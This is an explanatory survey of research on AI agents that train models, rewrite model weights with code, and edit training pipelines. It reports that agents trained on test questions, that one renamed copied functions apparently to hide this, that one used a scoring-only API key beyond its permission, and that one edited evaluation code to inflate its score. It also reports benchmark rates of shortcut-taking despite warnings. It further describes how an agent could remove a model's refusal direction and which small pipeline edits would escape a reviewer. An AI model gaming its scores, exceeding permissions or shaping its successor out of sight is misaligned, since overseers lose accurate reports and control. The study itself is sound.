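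To get an overall score, they gave each test a weight proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^{\text{instruct}} - s_i^{\text{base}}}$$

where $s_i^{\text{base}}$ is the average score of the untrained models on test $i$ and $s_i^{\text{instruct}}$ is that of the official instruction-tuned versions. A test on which the developers' own training brought only a small gain therefore counts for more.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the official instruction-tuned models. The agent closed over a third of the gap between the untrained and instruction-tuned models, but a better prompt alone could have produced most of that gain. The untrained models often gave correct answers in the wrong format, and they scored 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples.

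The scores on individual tests support this. Opus 4.6's largest gain was in function calling, from 1.5% to 75.9%. Although this test has the lowest weight of the seven, it accounts for about 5.6 of the 15.7 points by which the agent improved the overall score. Another 3.8 points come from the science test, where the score rose from 8.5% to 25.5%. Random guessing would give 25% on its multiple-choice questions, so the models mainly learned to give answers in the required format.

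Agents beat the official models on a few narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max got Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version, and an agent got SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for the official version. The agent was training Gemma for one test, while Google was training a general-purpose assistant. The result still matters for escalation, because a company's agent might well have a use for a model that does one narrow job.

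### Shortcuts

Rank and colleagues forbade the agents to train on test questions, alter the test software or submit a model they had not fine-tuned from the one provided. A separate AI agent read the code from each run and judged whether the run had broken the rules on data and models. Flagged runs received the untrained model's score. Among the agents added in a later round of testing, the judge flagged five for training on test material, 23 times in total.

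Some violations were blatant. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of the science test, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that this was to overfit to the test. Opus 4.6 copied coding problems from the test into its training data and in one case added a suffix to the function names, which Rank and colleagues interpreted as an attempt to hide the copying. After its own training runs produced only garbage, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official instruction-tuned model and explained this in the script.

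The researchers gave GPT-5.1 Codex Max a key to OpenAI's models for scoring only. About two and a half hours into one run, the agent noted that it wasn't allowed to use the key to generate training data. Around hour seven, after several failed attempts, it used the key for that purpose. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the agent's context by then, in which case the agent forgot the rule rather than defied it. Either way, a rule that exists only in the prompt is a weak barrier in a job this long.

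In early trials with simpler instructions, a Codex agent edited the model evaluation software to inflate its score. It had permission to train a model, so this edit took it from the weight level to the code level.

The most successful agent, Opus 4.6, was also flagged most often, 12 times in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding such shortcuts. That may be true, but the evidence is weak, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second and had no flags, and Opus 4.6 had three times as many runs as the agents that the researchers tested only once. The judge could also have missed some cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which produced the 89% result, trained on test data in several of its other function-calling runs after mistaking a file labelled "train" for legitimate training data.

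All of these shortcuts raise the score a company would look at before promoting a checkpoint. If the server automatically loaded the highest-scoring model, it could replace a better model with one that had memorised the test.

### Later scores, and the effect of the scaffold

The scores have risen quickly. A conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent. *TrainExplorer* (2026) collects newer results and introduces its own system. A planning agent first picks promising methods from a library of over 300 research papers, then other agents change one part of the training process at a time to see which changes help.

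| Who did the training | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Nobody (untrained models) | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | 9.9% |
| Nobody, with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 23.2% |
| GLM-5.2 in Claude Code | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 32.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 36.2% |
| GLM-5.2 in *TrainExplorer* | 39.0% |
| The models' developers | 51.1% |

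Better prompting of the untrained models can no longer account for most of the score. The newer agents also do much better on tests where the early ones made only moderate gains. GPT-5.6 Sol brought the coding score to 64.0%, compared with 24.7% for Opus 4.6 and 71.5% for the official models. Results in competition mathematics are still poor, with *TrainExplorer* at 11.4% compared with 29.2% for the official models.

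Part of the improvement comes from scaffolds rather than models. GLM-5.2 gained over seven points when it moved from Claude Code to *TrainExplorer*. In the original benchmark, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold but only 7.7% in an open-source one, and 7.7% is about what the untrained models scored. Claude Opus 4.5 did equally well in both scaffolds, so the effect isn't universal. Where the scaffold does matter, an agent allowed to edit only its scaffold could become better at training models without changing its own weights. People designed the scaffolds in these comparisons, and whether an agent could find the same improvements itself is an open question.

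*TrainExplorer* picks whichever checkpoint scored highest during the search as its final one, so the winning score can be inflated by luck. Suppose an agent makes ten checkpoints that would each solve 10% of problems of a certain kind, and tries each on 30 problems. The best of the ten will score about 19% on average, purely by luck. *TrainExplorer* then tests the chosen checkpoint three more times on the full test and reports the mean, which removes the luck in how the model happened to answer. But the checkpoint may still suit those questions better than new ones.

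### A system that switches between scaffold and weights

In *PostTrainBench*, the agents had instructions to train a model. In *SIA*, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a closed model, chose between editing the scaffold and training gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight OpenAI model that did the tasks. Claude had no fixed rule for when to switch, but on all three tasks it began with scaffold edits and turned to training when the gains had stalled.

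| Task | Start | Scaffold edits only | With weight updates | Earlier best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching criminal cases to charges (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| Writing fast GPU code (microseconds, lower is better) | about 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 | 1,161 |
| Cleaning up gene-activity data (score from 0 to 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

The GPU task was to speed up one operation in AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Scaffold edits hardly helped, leaving the code more than ten times slower than the earlier best. After weight updates, it was 12% faster than the earlier best. In the gene task, the model had to tune an existing method for filling in the many false zeros in the measurements.

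*SIA* concludes that training gives the model knowledge that no scaffold edit can provide. The gene task is a poor example, because the gain there came after the trained model added two lines of code that round the results to whole numbers and remove negative ones. A programmer could have typed those lines into the scaffold, so the scaffold search's failure to find them shows only that the search was limited. Training also brought many additional attempts at each task, and *SIA* reports no comparison in which the untrained model got equally many.

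The size of the gains is also uncertain. An abstract for *SIA-W*, which appears to describe the same system, reports improvements over scaffold edits alone of 16 percentage points on the legal task and 19% on the gene task. These are close to the 20.1 points and 20% in *SIA*. For the GPU code, however, the abstract reports a 19% cut in running time, while *SIA* reports 91.9%. Both report that weight updates helped on every task, but the larger GPU result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

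The researchers wrote the task descriptions and automatic checkers in advance, chose the model to train, fixed the adapter's rank and the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), and connected everything to a platform that could run the jobs. Claude decided when to train and which of several known algorithms to use. It didn't have to find a GPU, obtain a credential or persuade anyone to promote a checkpoint, which could be the hardest steps for an agent inside an ordinary company.

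## Rewriting weights directly with code

*SIA* and the agents in *PostTrainBench* changed weights by running training jobs. A program can also change them without a training job, because a weights file is just data, stored as named tables of numbers called tensors. A short Python script can open the file, multiply some of the numbers by 0.95 and save it. A server will load the new version normally as long as the tables keep their names and shapes. If the bug-fixing agent can write to the folder that holds its model, it already has the tools to do this.

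The hard part is choosing which weights to change. In *Self-WSP*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) applied 352 random edits, one at a time, to a small language model and tested each edited model on 128 school maths questions. The score fell below the range of ordinary random variation for 78 edits and rose above it for 24. The figure of 24 overstates the successes, because the range excluded the top 5% of ordinary variation, so about 18 edits would have scored above it even if none had any effect.

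### How to find a useful edit

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token (a word or part of one) has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. Suppose a model often repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. An editor, who may be a person or another model, gives the model practice questions and records the hidden states for answers that finished and answers that looped. The editor then averages the hidden states in each group, subtracts one average from the other, and scales the result to length 1. This gives a direction $u$ along which the two groups differ.

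Each layer adds to the hidden state through output matrices. If $W$ is one of these, the editor can weaken what it writes along $u$ by a fraction $\alpha$:

$$W' = W - \alpha\, u u^{\top} W$$

For example, if $W$ writes $(3, 4)$, $u$ is $(1, 0)$ and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the new matrix writes $(1.5, 4)$. The editor then runs the old and new versions on the same questions with the same random seeds. If the new version gets more answers right, the editor keeps the edit. Otherwise, it tries another layer or a smaller $\alpha$. Cruder edits include setting a block of weights to zero and capping the largest weights in a matrix.

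### GPT-6 Astra edits a smaller model

On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT published a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, in which a language model rewrote another model's weights with code. They asked GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model from OpenAI, to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, an Alibaba model with 0.8 billion weights, better at mathematics. The fullest press account, IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, reports that Qwen had a severe looping problem, with 85 of 96 trial answers reaching the limit of 32,768 tokens.

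Astra could read and change Qwen's weights in Python and have Qwen answer practice questions in up to 50 rounds. It did not use gradients, the calculations that show which way to move each weight during training. Astra traced the loops to a direction that layers 15 and 19 were writing, and weakened that direction in both layers by changing 131,072 weights, 0.016% of the total. The Russian business outlet Инк reports that the successful session lasted about 20.3 hours.

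| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition-style mathematics) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that reached the length limit | 93% | 33.1% |

Ling and colleagues ran the edited model themselves with the same sampling settings and got 49.5% on MATH-500 and 66.9% on GSM8K, so the result holds up under those settings. The gain probably doesn't mean that Qwen learned any mathematics. Astra also tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, but at best raised its MATH-500 score from 6.8% to 7.7%. Takehi and colleagues concluded that editing can remove an obstacle to abilities a model already has, but may not create new ones. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute cite an outside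 critique that the Qwen gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings. They add that the MIT group ran most of its conditions only once.

Astra can also write small networks from scratch. Takehi and colleagues had it produce all 20,486 weights of a network that plays the computer game Breakout, in one reply and without tools. Goworek and colleagues repeated this three times and got scores of 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 in the original. The networks were ordinary programs in an unusual format. Two models independently translated one back into Python, and both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. Recognising handwritten digits is much harder to reduce to rules. Astra's networks averaged 49.6% on that task, while a trained network of the same shape reached 96.7%. Nobody knows how to write out a language model's abilities as rules,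 so an agent is unlikely to write itself a successor this way.

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) are more pessimistic about editing language models. In *WeightBench*, they set 42 tasks on networks with up to 7 billion weights and concluded that frontier agents cannot yet patch language models or distinguish an impossible edit from a difficult one. This is hard to reconcile with the MIT result, unless Qwen's loops were unusually easy to fix. They may well have been, since they affected nearly every answer and Astra could weaken them by changing two layers.

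### A model edits its own weights

Astra edited a model thousands of times smaller than itself. Later in November, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) used the same model as both the editor and the model being edited in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. The paper is a preprint and covers only the Qwen3.5 family, in sizes of 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights.

At the start of each session, the model received a summary of how it had failed on practice maths problems. It could then run Python up to 200 times to read and change the weights, and run the model up to 20 times to test an edit or inspect hidden states. The software blocked gradients, optimizers (the programs that update weights during training), and code that started other processes or used the network. The edits affected only the version under test, so the model making them kept its original weights throughout the session.

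In the first design, the 27-billion-parameter model decided alone whether to submit its edit. It withdrew the edit from one session. In another session, it noticed that 80.5% of its answers reached the length limit, while 96% of those it finished were correct. It compared hidden states from 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers. After several edits that made things worse, it weakened the difference between them by 5% in layer 8. Accuracy on 490 held-out problems, which no session had used, rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

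Fan and colleagues then had the software test each edit once, on practice problems the model couldn't see, before the model chose whether to submit it. In the first eight sessions with this check, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised held-out accuracy by 6.6 points to 63.8%, and another reached 61.3%. The best edit just added 0.5 to a group of numbers in every linear-attention layer, the layers that keep a running summary of the text. Fewer answers then ran out of tokens.

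Fan and colleagues report that accuracy "only rises" over the eight sessions. Every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so the model wasn't building on its earlier improvements. If the sessions were independent, three edits would come out in ascending order of accuracy by chance one time in six.

The researchers also tested whether the model could repair damage. In a copy of the model, they overwrote eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with noise 200 times as large as the matrix's normal spread, and the copy then solved none of 200 held-out problems. The undamaged model edited the copy, but it had access only to the damaged weights, and its only information was that some values were corrupt. It eventually compared the largest weight in each matrix with the median weight and found a ratio of 1,397 in the damaged matrix and no more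 than 162.3 in any other. It then capped extreme values in that matrix and 19 others.

The repair raised the damaged copy's accuracy from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping only the damaged matrix would have given 55.0%, so the other 19 changes lowered accuracy. The repair also raised accuracy on image problems from 7.3% to 70.2%, although the model had tested it only on text, which is good evidence that it fixed the underlying fault. A healthy copy worked out the repair, and the damage was large enough for a simple search for outliers to find, so Fan and colleagues are too generous in comparing the repair to an injured animal recovering.

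The smaller models all failed. Most of the 2-billion-parameter model's code didn't run, and it made no edits. The 4-billion model added random noise to its weights, kept going after tests showed that it could no longer solve anything, and withdrew the edits only at the end. The 9-billion model submitted an edit that cut its held-out accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Neither of the other two repaired its damaged copy. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but most of this comparison rests on one session per model size and task.

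### Improvement without understanding

*Self-WSP* suggests that a small model can do this too. Ling and colleagues got large gains by having Qwen3.5-0.8B edit itself, though in a much more restrictive setup. The model picked one or two tensors from a list of 318, saw some of their values and averages, and chose a block and one of seven operations, such as multiplying it by a number or setting it to zero. A fixed program outside the model tested each edit on practice questions and kept it if the model got enough additional answers right. The edited model then proposed the next edit, so in this system the changes did accumulate.

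The best runs raised scores from 11.8% to 62.2% on GSM8K and from 7.0% to 32.2% on MATH-500. One model reached 24.2% on MATH-500 after changing just 16 numbers, which control how quickly the first layer forgets earlier text. However, these are the best of many runs. Ling and colleagues also chose some runs in advance to test regardless of how they turned out. In the setup that gave the best results from the original weights, those runs gained an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500.

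*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that a model may find edits that improve a benchmark through search rather than understanding, and this was mostly the case in *Self-WSP*. When the software listed the tensors in layer order, 62% of the model's valid edits were in the first layer. Many of the numbers it used were averages it had just read. Its explanations were often nonsense, and one was only the price of a chair, copied from an answer to a maths question.

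Ling and colleagues replaced the model with a random generator and kept the rest of the loop. Random search did as well as the model on GSM8K, with a best score of 32.8% against the model's 31.9%. On MATH-500, random search found no improvement within the same budget, while the model reached 17.3%, so the model's choices did help. Letting the edited model propose later edits brought no clear benefit over an editor that kept its original weights, which weakens the case for seeing the system as an early form of runaway self-improvement.

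The fixed program may explain why a 0.8-billion-parameter model succeeded where Fan and colleagues' 4- and 9-billion-parameter models failed. Those models had to run their own experiments and did it badly. For instance, the 9-billion-parameter model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so it could not have detected an edit that made it fail problems it had previously got right. Ling and colleagues' program made such mistakes much less likely. An agent that can rewrite its scaffold could write a similar program, and might then find useful edits that its model could not find alone.

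### What an agent would need

A company that blocks training software and watches for training jobs would not stop a model from rewriting weights directly with code. Fan and colleagues blocked training, and the model could still improve itself with a script and a limited number of test runs. Those runs use the same calculations as ordinary use of the model, and the sessions that produced the largest gains took a few hours on a single GPU. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) compares these edits with fine-tuning on six tasks, giving the editor sixteen examples, at most fifty runs of the model and no gradients. It found that the edits could match fine-tuning, although one editor did worse in a more restricted version once unfinished runs counted against it.

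This route requires write access to the weights file or control over which file the server loads, so an agent that calls a closed model from an outside provider can't use it. In all these experiments, the researchers handed over the weights and asked for an edit, and none of the edited models was deployed.

The best results so far come from small models or are gains of a few percentage points, and most involve models that fail to finish their answers. A company could probably fix some of those failures by changing the sampling settings. Nobody has shown an agent using direct edits to make a frontier model better at writing software or doing research.

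According to Hindustan Times, Fazl Barez, an Oxford AI researcher not involved in the MIT work, thinks Astra's abilities probably emerged only because its training included earlier experiments in which people did the same thing. Goworek and colleagues also suggest that newer models may have been trained on more of this research, though they consider training on coding tasks another likely cause. If Barez is right, these results give less reason to expect models to invent new ways of improving themselves.

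An agent could still cause harm using only published methods. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues traced language models' refusals of harmful requests to a single direction, and showed that removing it from the weights largely stopped the refusals. An agent with write access could copy that method. It could also break the model by accident, as the 9-billion model did. If the bug-fixing agent saved a broken edit over the company's only copy of a shared checkpoint, every agent that used the checkpoint would fail the next time its server loaded the file.

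## Editing the software that trains the next model

An agent that has no access to any weights can still help determine what the next model is like by editing the training pipeline, which is the code, settings, data, reward functions and tests that together produce a checkpoint. AI companies increasingly ask agents to write that code. The company's own training run then carries the agent's edits into the new weights, so the agent doesn't have to find a GPU or work out which numbers in a weights file to change.

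### The parts of a training pipeline

Suppose the bug-fixing company starts training its own coding model and gives its agent write access to the training pipeline's repository. The agent could then edit any of the parts below. Training data is also part of the pipeline, but an agent can influence it without editing software.

| Part | A small edit | Effect on the new model | What a reviewer would see |
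|---|---|---|---|
| Training script | Train on users' messages as well as the model's replies | It also learns to write like its users | One changed line, and a training run that looks normal |
| Settings | Raise the learning rate tenfold | It may lose earlier skills, or training may fail | One changed number in a file that changes every week |
| Low-level numerical code | Store the weights less precisely | Small improvements get lost in rounding | Code that only specialists can follow |
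| Reward function | Add a bonus for short answers | It may answer quickly rather than correctly | A few plain lines with unpredictable effects |
| Grader (a program or model that judges answers) | Count a timeout as a pass | It learns to write programs that never finish | One line of error handling |
| Tests | Delete tests that seem unreliable | The weights stay the same, but faults go unnoticed | Routine maintenance |
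| Checkpoint selection | Rank checkpoints by coding score alone | The company releases a different checkpoint from the same run | A short edit, with no change to training |

The numerical code does the arithmetic on the chip, in small programs called kernels. A mistake there can be hard to notice. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart. If training adds 0.001 to a weight of 1 a thousand times, the weight should end up at 2. But 1.001 is closer to 1 than to the next available number, 1.0078, so software that rounds to the nearest number after each step leaves the weight at 1. Engineers usually avoid this by keeping a more precise copy of the weights. If an agent removed that copy to save memory, the resulting model would be worse, but no error message would appear.

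Reward functions are easier to read, but their effects are harder to predict. Suppose the new model gets a reward of 1 for each correct bug fix. It can work carefully and succeed 70% of the time, or work quickly and succeed 55% of the time, so training favours careful work. The agent, asked to cut computing costs, adds a bonus of 0.2 for answers under 500 words, which only the quick answers get. Quick work now averages a reward of 0.75, compared with 0.70 for careful work, so training favours the method that fails more often.

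Editing tests can affect whether a model is released, even if its weights stay the same. If a model passes 180 of 200 tests, it scores 90%. If the agent deletes ten of the failed tests as unreliable, the score rises to 180 out of 190, or almost 95%. A company that requires 94% for release would now release the model.

A reviewer can check a faster kernel by running the old and new versions on the same inputs and comparing the results. A reward function has no equivalent check, because the usual reason for editing one is to get different behaviour. The only full test is to train a model with the edited function.

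### Autoresearch: keeping whatever lowers the loss

In 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a small project called autoresearch in which an agent edits a training script by itself. The script contains the design of a small language model, the optimizer and the training loop. A second file, which the agent must not edit, prepares the data and measures the results. A person writes a third file, which contains the agent's instructions in English.

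Data Science Dojo, a training company, describes a loop in which the agent reads the code (about 630 lines), edits the script, trains the model for five minutes and checks the score. If the score has improved, the agent saves the edit in git, which tracks versions of code. Otherwise it restores the previous version. In an announcement quoted by Garry's List, Karpathy says the saved edits accumulate as the agent finds better designs and settings.

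The score is in bits per byte, on text that the model did not train on:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\sum_i \log_2 p_i}{\text{number of bytes}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th token based on the tokens before it. A six-letter token with a probability of 1/8 adds 3 bits over 6 bytes, or 0.5 bits per byte. A lower score means the model predicted the text better. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens keeps the comparison fair when the agent changes the model's vocabulary.

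At five minutes each, the agent can run about 96 experiments in an eight-hour night. Some edits will survive through luck. Suppose it tries 100 edits that make no real difference, and the score varies at random from run to run. The first edit has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the starting score, the second has a 1 in 3 chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. The expected number of useless edits that the agent keeps is

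$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{101} \approx 4.2$$

The best score will also be inflated by luck, as with *TrainExplorer*'s checkpoints.

The agent keeps the edits that make the model learn fastest in five minutes on one particular GPU, and a learning rate that is ideal for a five-minute run might ruin a three-month run. Someone would have to test the edits at a larger scale before using them on an important model. The model that autoresearch trains is also far too small to replace the one that powers the agent, so the edits don't affect the agent unless a developer applies them to a larger training run.

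Pipeline editing is about as visible here as it can be, because the history contains each successful edit. At a large company, many teams and agents edit the same pipeline at once, and the company often can't afford to train a model to test each edit separately.

### AlphaEvolve: faster training for Gemini

Google has used agent-written code to train its main models. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent that repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its score. Two Gemini models propose new versions, with the faster model providing a wide range of ideas and the stronger one providing better ideas. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each version. A database stores the programs and selects earlier ones for the next prompt.

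AlphaEvolve found a better way to split a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones. This made one of Gemini's kernels 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. If "23% faster" means 1.23 times the speed, the kernel now takes 19% less time. It must then have accounted for about 5% of Gemini's training time, because 19% of 5% is about 1%.

Google points out that these savings apply to the models underlying AlphaEvolve, so the system has helped to train its own successors. So far this is a weak form of self-improvement. Ten successive cuts of 1% would shorten training by less than 10%, and a correct new kernel produces almost the same weights as the old one, apart from rounding differences. A faster kernel improves the next model mainly if Google uses the saved time for more training.

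According to VentureBeat, Google's chip designers checked another of AlphaEvolve's edits, a change to an arithmetic circuit, before it went into a planned chip. *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report from Google DeepMind, says that by May 2026 Google was using AlphaEvolve's optimized algorithms across critical parts of its infrastructure. All the performance figures come from Google.

AlphaEvolve needs a score that measures what people want, which is unusually easy to provide when the goal is speed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used it to redesign a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, as part of an effort to automate safety research. AlphaEvolve started from a simple probe and closed about half the gap in test error between it and the best one available. But in a typical project, the researchers first ran AlphaEvolve on a small scale,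 found that results on held-out data lagged behind the score it was optimizing, and had to work out why before starting a larger run. If they had looked only at the optimized score, they would have thought the probe was better than it was.

### Hyperagents: a frozen model that writes rewards

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the Darwin Gödel Machine so that agents could also rewrite the code that proposes their next edits. The language model behind the agents stayed frozen, but in one task the agents changed the weights of a different model by writing reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot. A reinforcement learning program used each function to train the robot's policy, the neural network that controls its movements.

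Each agent received a description of what the robot should do and wrote the reward as code. The agents practised writing rewards for walking forward. The final test was to write a reward that made the robot raise its torso as high as possible, which they had never practised.

| Source of the reward function | Median test score |
|---|---|
| The starting agent | 0.060 |
| Best agents when the editing procedure couldn't change | 0.213 |
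| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to the task | 0.348 |
| The standard reward, which directly rewards the test score | 0.348 |
| Best agents from *Hyperagents* | 0.372 |

The starting agent scored 0.060 partly because it often wrote rewards that didn't run at all. Later agents eliminated those failures by keeping notes on which variables the simulator recognised, so the rise is less impressive than it looks. The lead over the hand-adapted system wasn't statistically significant over five runs.

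A reviewer would probably prefer the standard reward, since it rewards exactly what the test measures, but it trained a slightly worse policy. The best agents' rewards almost always taught the robot to jump, while those from the hand-adapted system often left it standing tall, which scores lower. If people can't tell which of two short reward functions is better for a simulated robot, they will have even more trouble judging rewards for a language model that has to be helpful, honest and good at programming.

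Zhang and colleagues kept the evaluation fixed and the test tasks out of the agents' reach, and ran the agents' code in containers without general internet access. They acknowledge that this doesn't prevent agents from gaming the score used in training. As with EUREKA, the robot's policy couldn't influence the agents in return, because it couldn't write code. If the trained model had been a language model that later took over the agents' job, the agents would have been designing part of their successor.

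### How often agents take a planted shortcut

An agent that edits a pipeline is usually trying to improve a score, and it can sometimes do so without improving the model. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when a shortcut is available but unnecessary. They gave agents small tables of invented data and asked them to write a program that predicts one column from the others. The agents could test their programs on a public test set as often as they liked. A hidden test set without the shortcut then showed whether the improvement was real.

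In the first task, rows come in groups that share an identifier, and a row from group $e$ has the target

$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

The first term depends on the row's features $x$ and is what the program should learn. The second is a random offset for the group, like the error of a thermometer that always reads a certain amount too high or too low. A program can learn each thermometer's offset by averaging its past readings. This works on the public test set, which has the same thermometers, but doesn't help on the hidden test set, which has new ones.

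In the second task, the training data contained near-copies of each public test row, with the same target. In the third, the targets were coin flips, so an honest agent could only report that nothing beats guessing.

Two AI judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking, meaning the submitted program scored well without doing what the task intended. Half of the runs included a warning against shortcuts such as duplicated rows and overlapping groups.

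| Agent | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All | 60.2% | 54.0% |

Kimi K2.5's rate is low partly because it logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. The kind of task also made a large difference. The rate was 82.5% with overlapping groups, 72.5% with near-copies and 16.3% with coin flips.

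The judges' instructions covered both deliberate cheating and ordinary optimization that happened to fit the wrong target, so 57.1% should not be read as the rate of deliberate cheating. Without the warning, using the identifiers is arguably good practice, because a data scientist who expected to see the same thermometers again would correct for them. The 54.0% with the warning is better evidence of a problem, since those agents had been told not to do this.

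Prasad and colleagues also had an AI judge look for signs that the agents recognised what they were doing. Six of the seven agents showed awareness in at least 88% of their runs that both judges had flagged. But an agent could count as aware just for describing the shortcut as a successful strategy. DeepSeek V4 Pro did this in 77.9% of its flagged runs and questioned whether the method was valid in only 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the method in 34.7% of its flagged runs and submitted the program anyway.

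Before building the benchmark, the researchers ran the original autoresearch with five agents and saw no cheating, even when they told the agents that the results were for a funding demo. They attribute this to autoresearch's clear instructions and its requirement to log every experiment. In three trial runs on *PostTrainBench*, adding a logging instruction also seemed to stop the cheating. But the agents in BaitBench had to keep a similar log, and more than half still took the shortcut. Asking them to judge whether each experiment was valid as they logged it didn't help either. With that request, 56.3% of runs were flagged, compared with 55.6% without it.

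The tables were small and synthetic, and several of the agents now have stronger successors, so these percentages don't apply to real training pipelines. The results still show that when an agent can see the test set, a higher score is weak evidence that its edit improved anything.

### What the AI companies report

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at the company, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have given a higher estimate, 90% or more, that includes scripts and experimental code. Neither figure measures how much training code Claude writes, because Anthropic's code also runs its products.

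Several other figures in the report are more directly about building models:

- Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how slow the starting code is.
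- When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little guidance. Claude found the debugging setting responsible in about two hours.
- Agents running on Claude worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's potential. Two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. People chose the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

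The report also describes a test of research judgement, in which Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked models for a better next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's actual next step 64% of the time. But when the researcher's next step was strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

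The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Suppose writing code took half of a researcher's time and is now eight times faster. The same work then takes $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{16} = \frac{9}{16}$ as long, so the researcher is only about 1.8 times faster overall.

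In September 2026 Anthropic reported, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind these figures. The same month, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

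OpenAI also advertised in July that one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had helped to post-train a smaller one, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. Post-training turns a raw model into an assistant, so this would be a clear case of one model shaping another. But researchers who searched the 81-page system card, OpenAI's description of the models' safety and abilities, found no mention of Sol's role in training Luna.

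The companies reported all of these figures themselves, and nobody outside them can check the underlying logs. They have commercial reasons to make their models sound capable. They may also have reasons to sound worried, since Anthropic uses the report to argue that the world should have the option of slowing AI development.

By these accounts, people still choose which problems to work on, set the goals and approve changes to the code. But Anthropic describes human code review as a new bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. In a retrospective test, that reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is still useful as an extra check, but a reviewer from the same model family as the programmer may well miss the same mistakes.

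### An independent test of open-ended research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), who found the gap in OpenAI's system card, had run their own test of AI-led research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't find the answers online. Researchers who had written the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded what the agents wrote.

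Each agent had six days, $3,000 in credit for the model, rented GPUs and full use of a computer with internet access. One had to study how to control the personas a language model adopts, and the other had to design a detector that warns when new data differs from a tabular model's earlier data.

The graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the experiments poorly chosen and the writing almost impossible to understand. The second agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could be useful.

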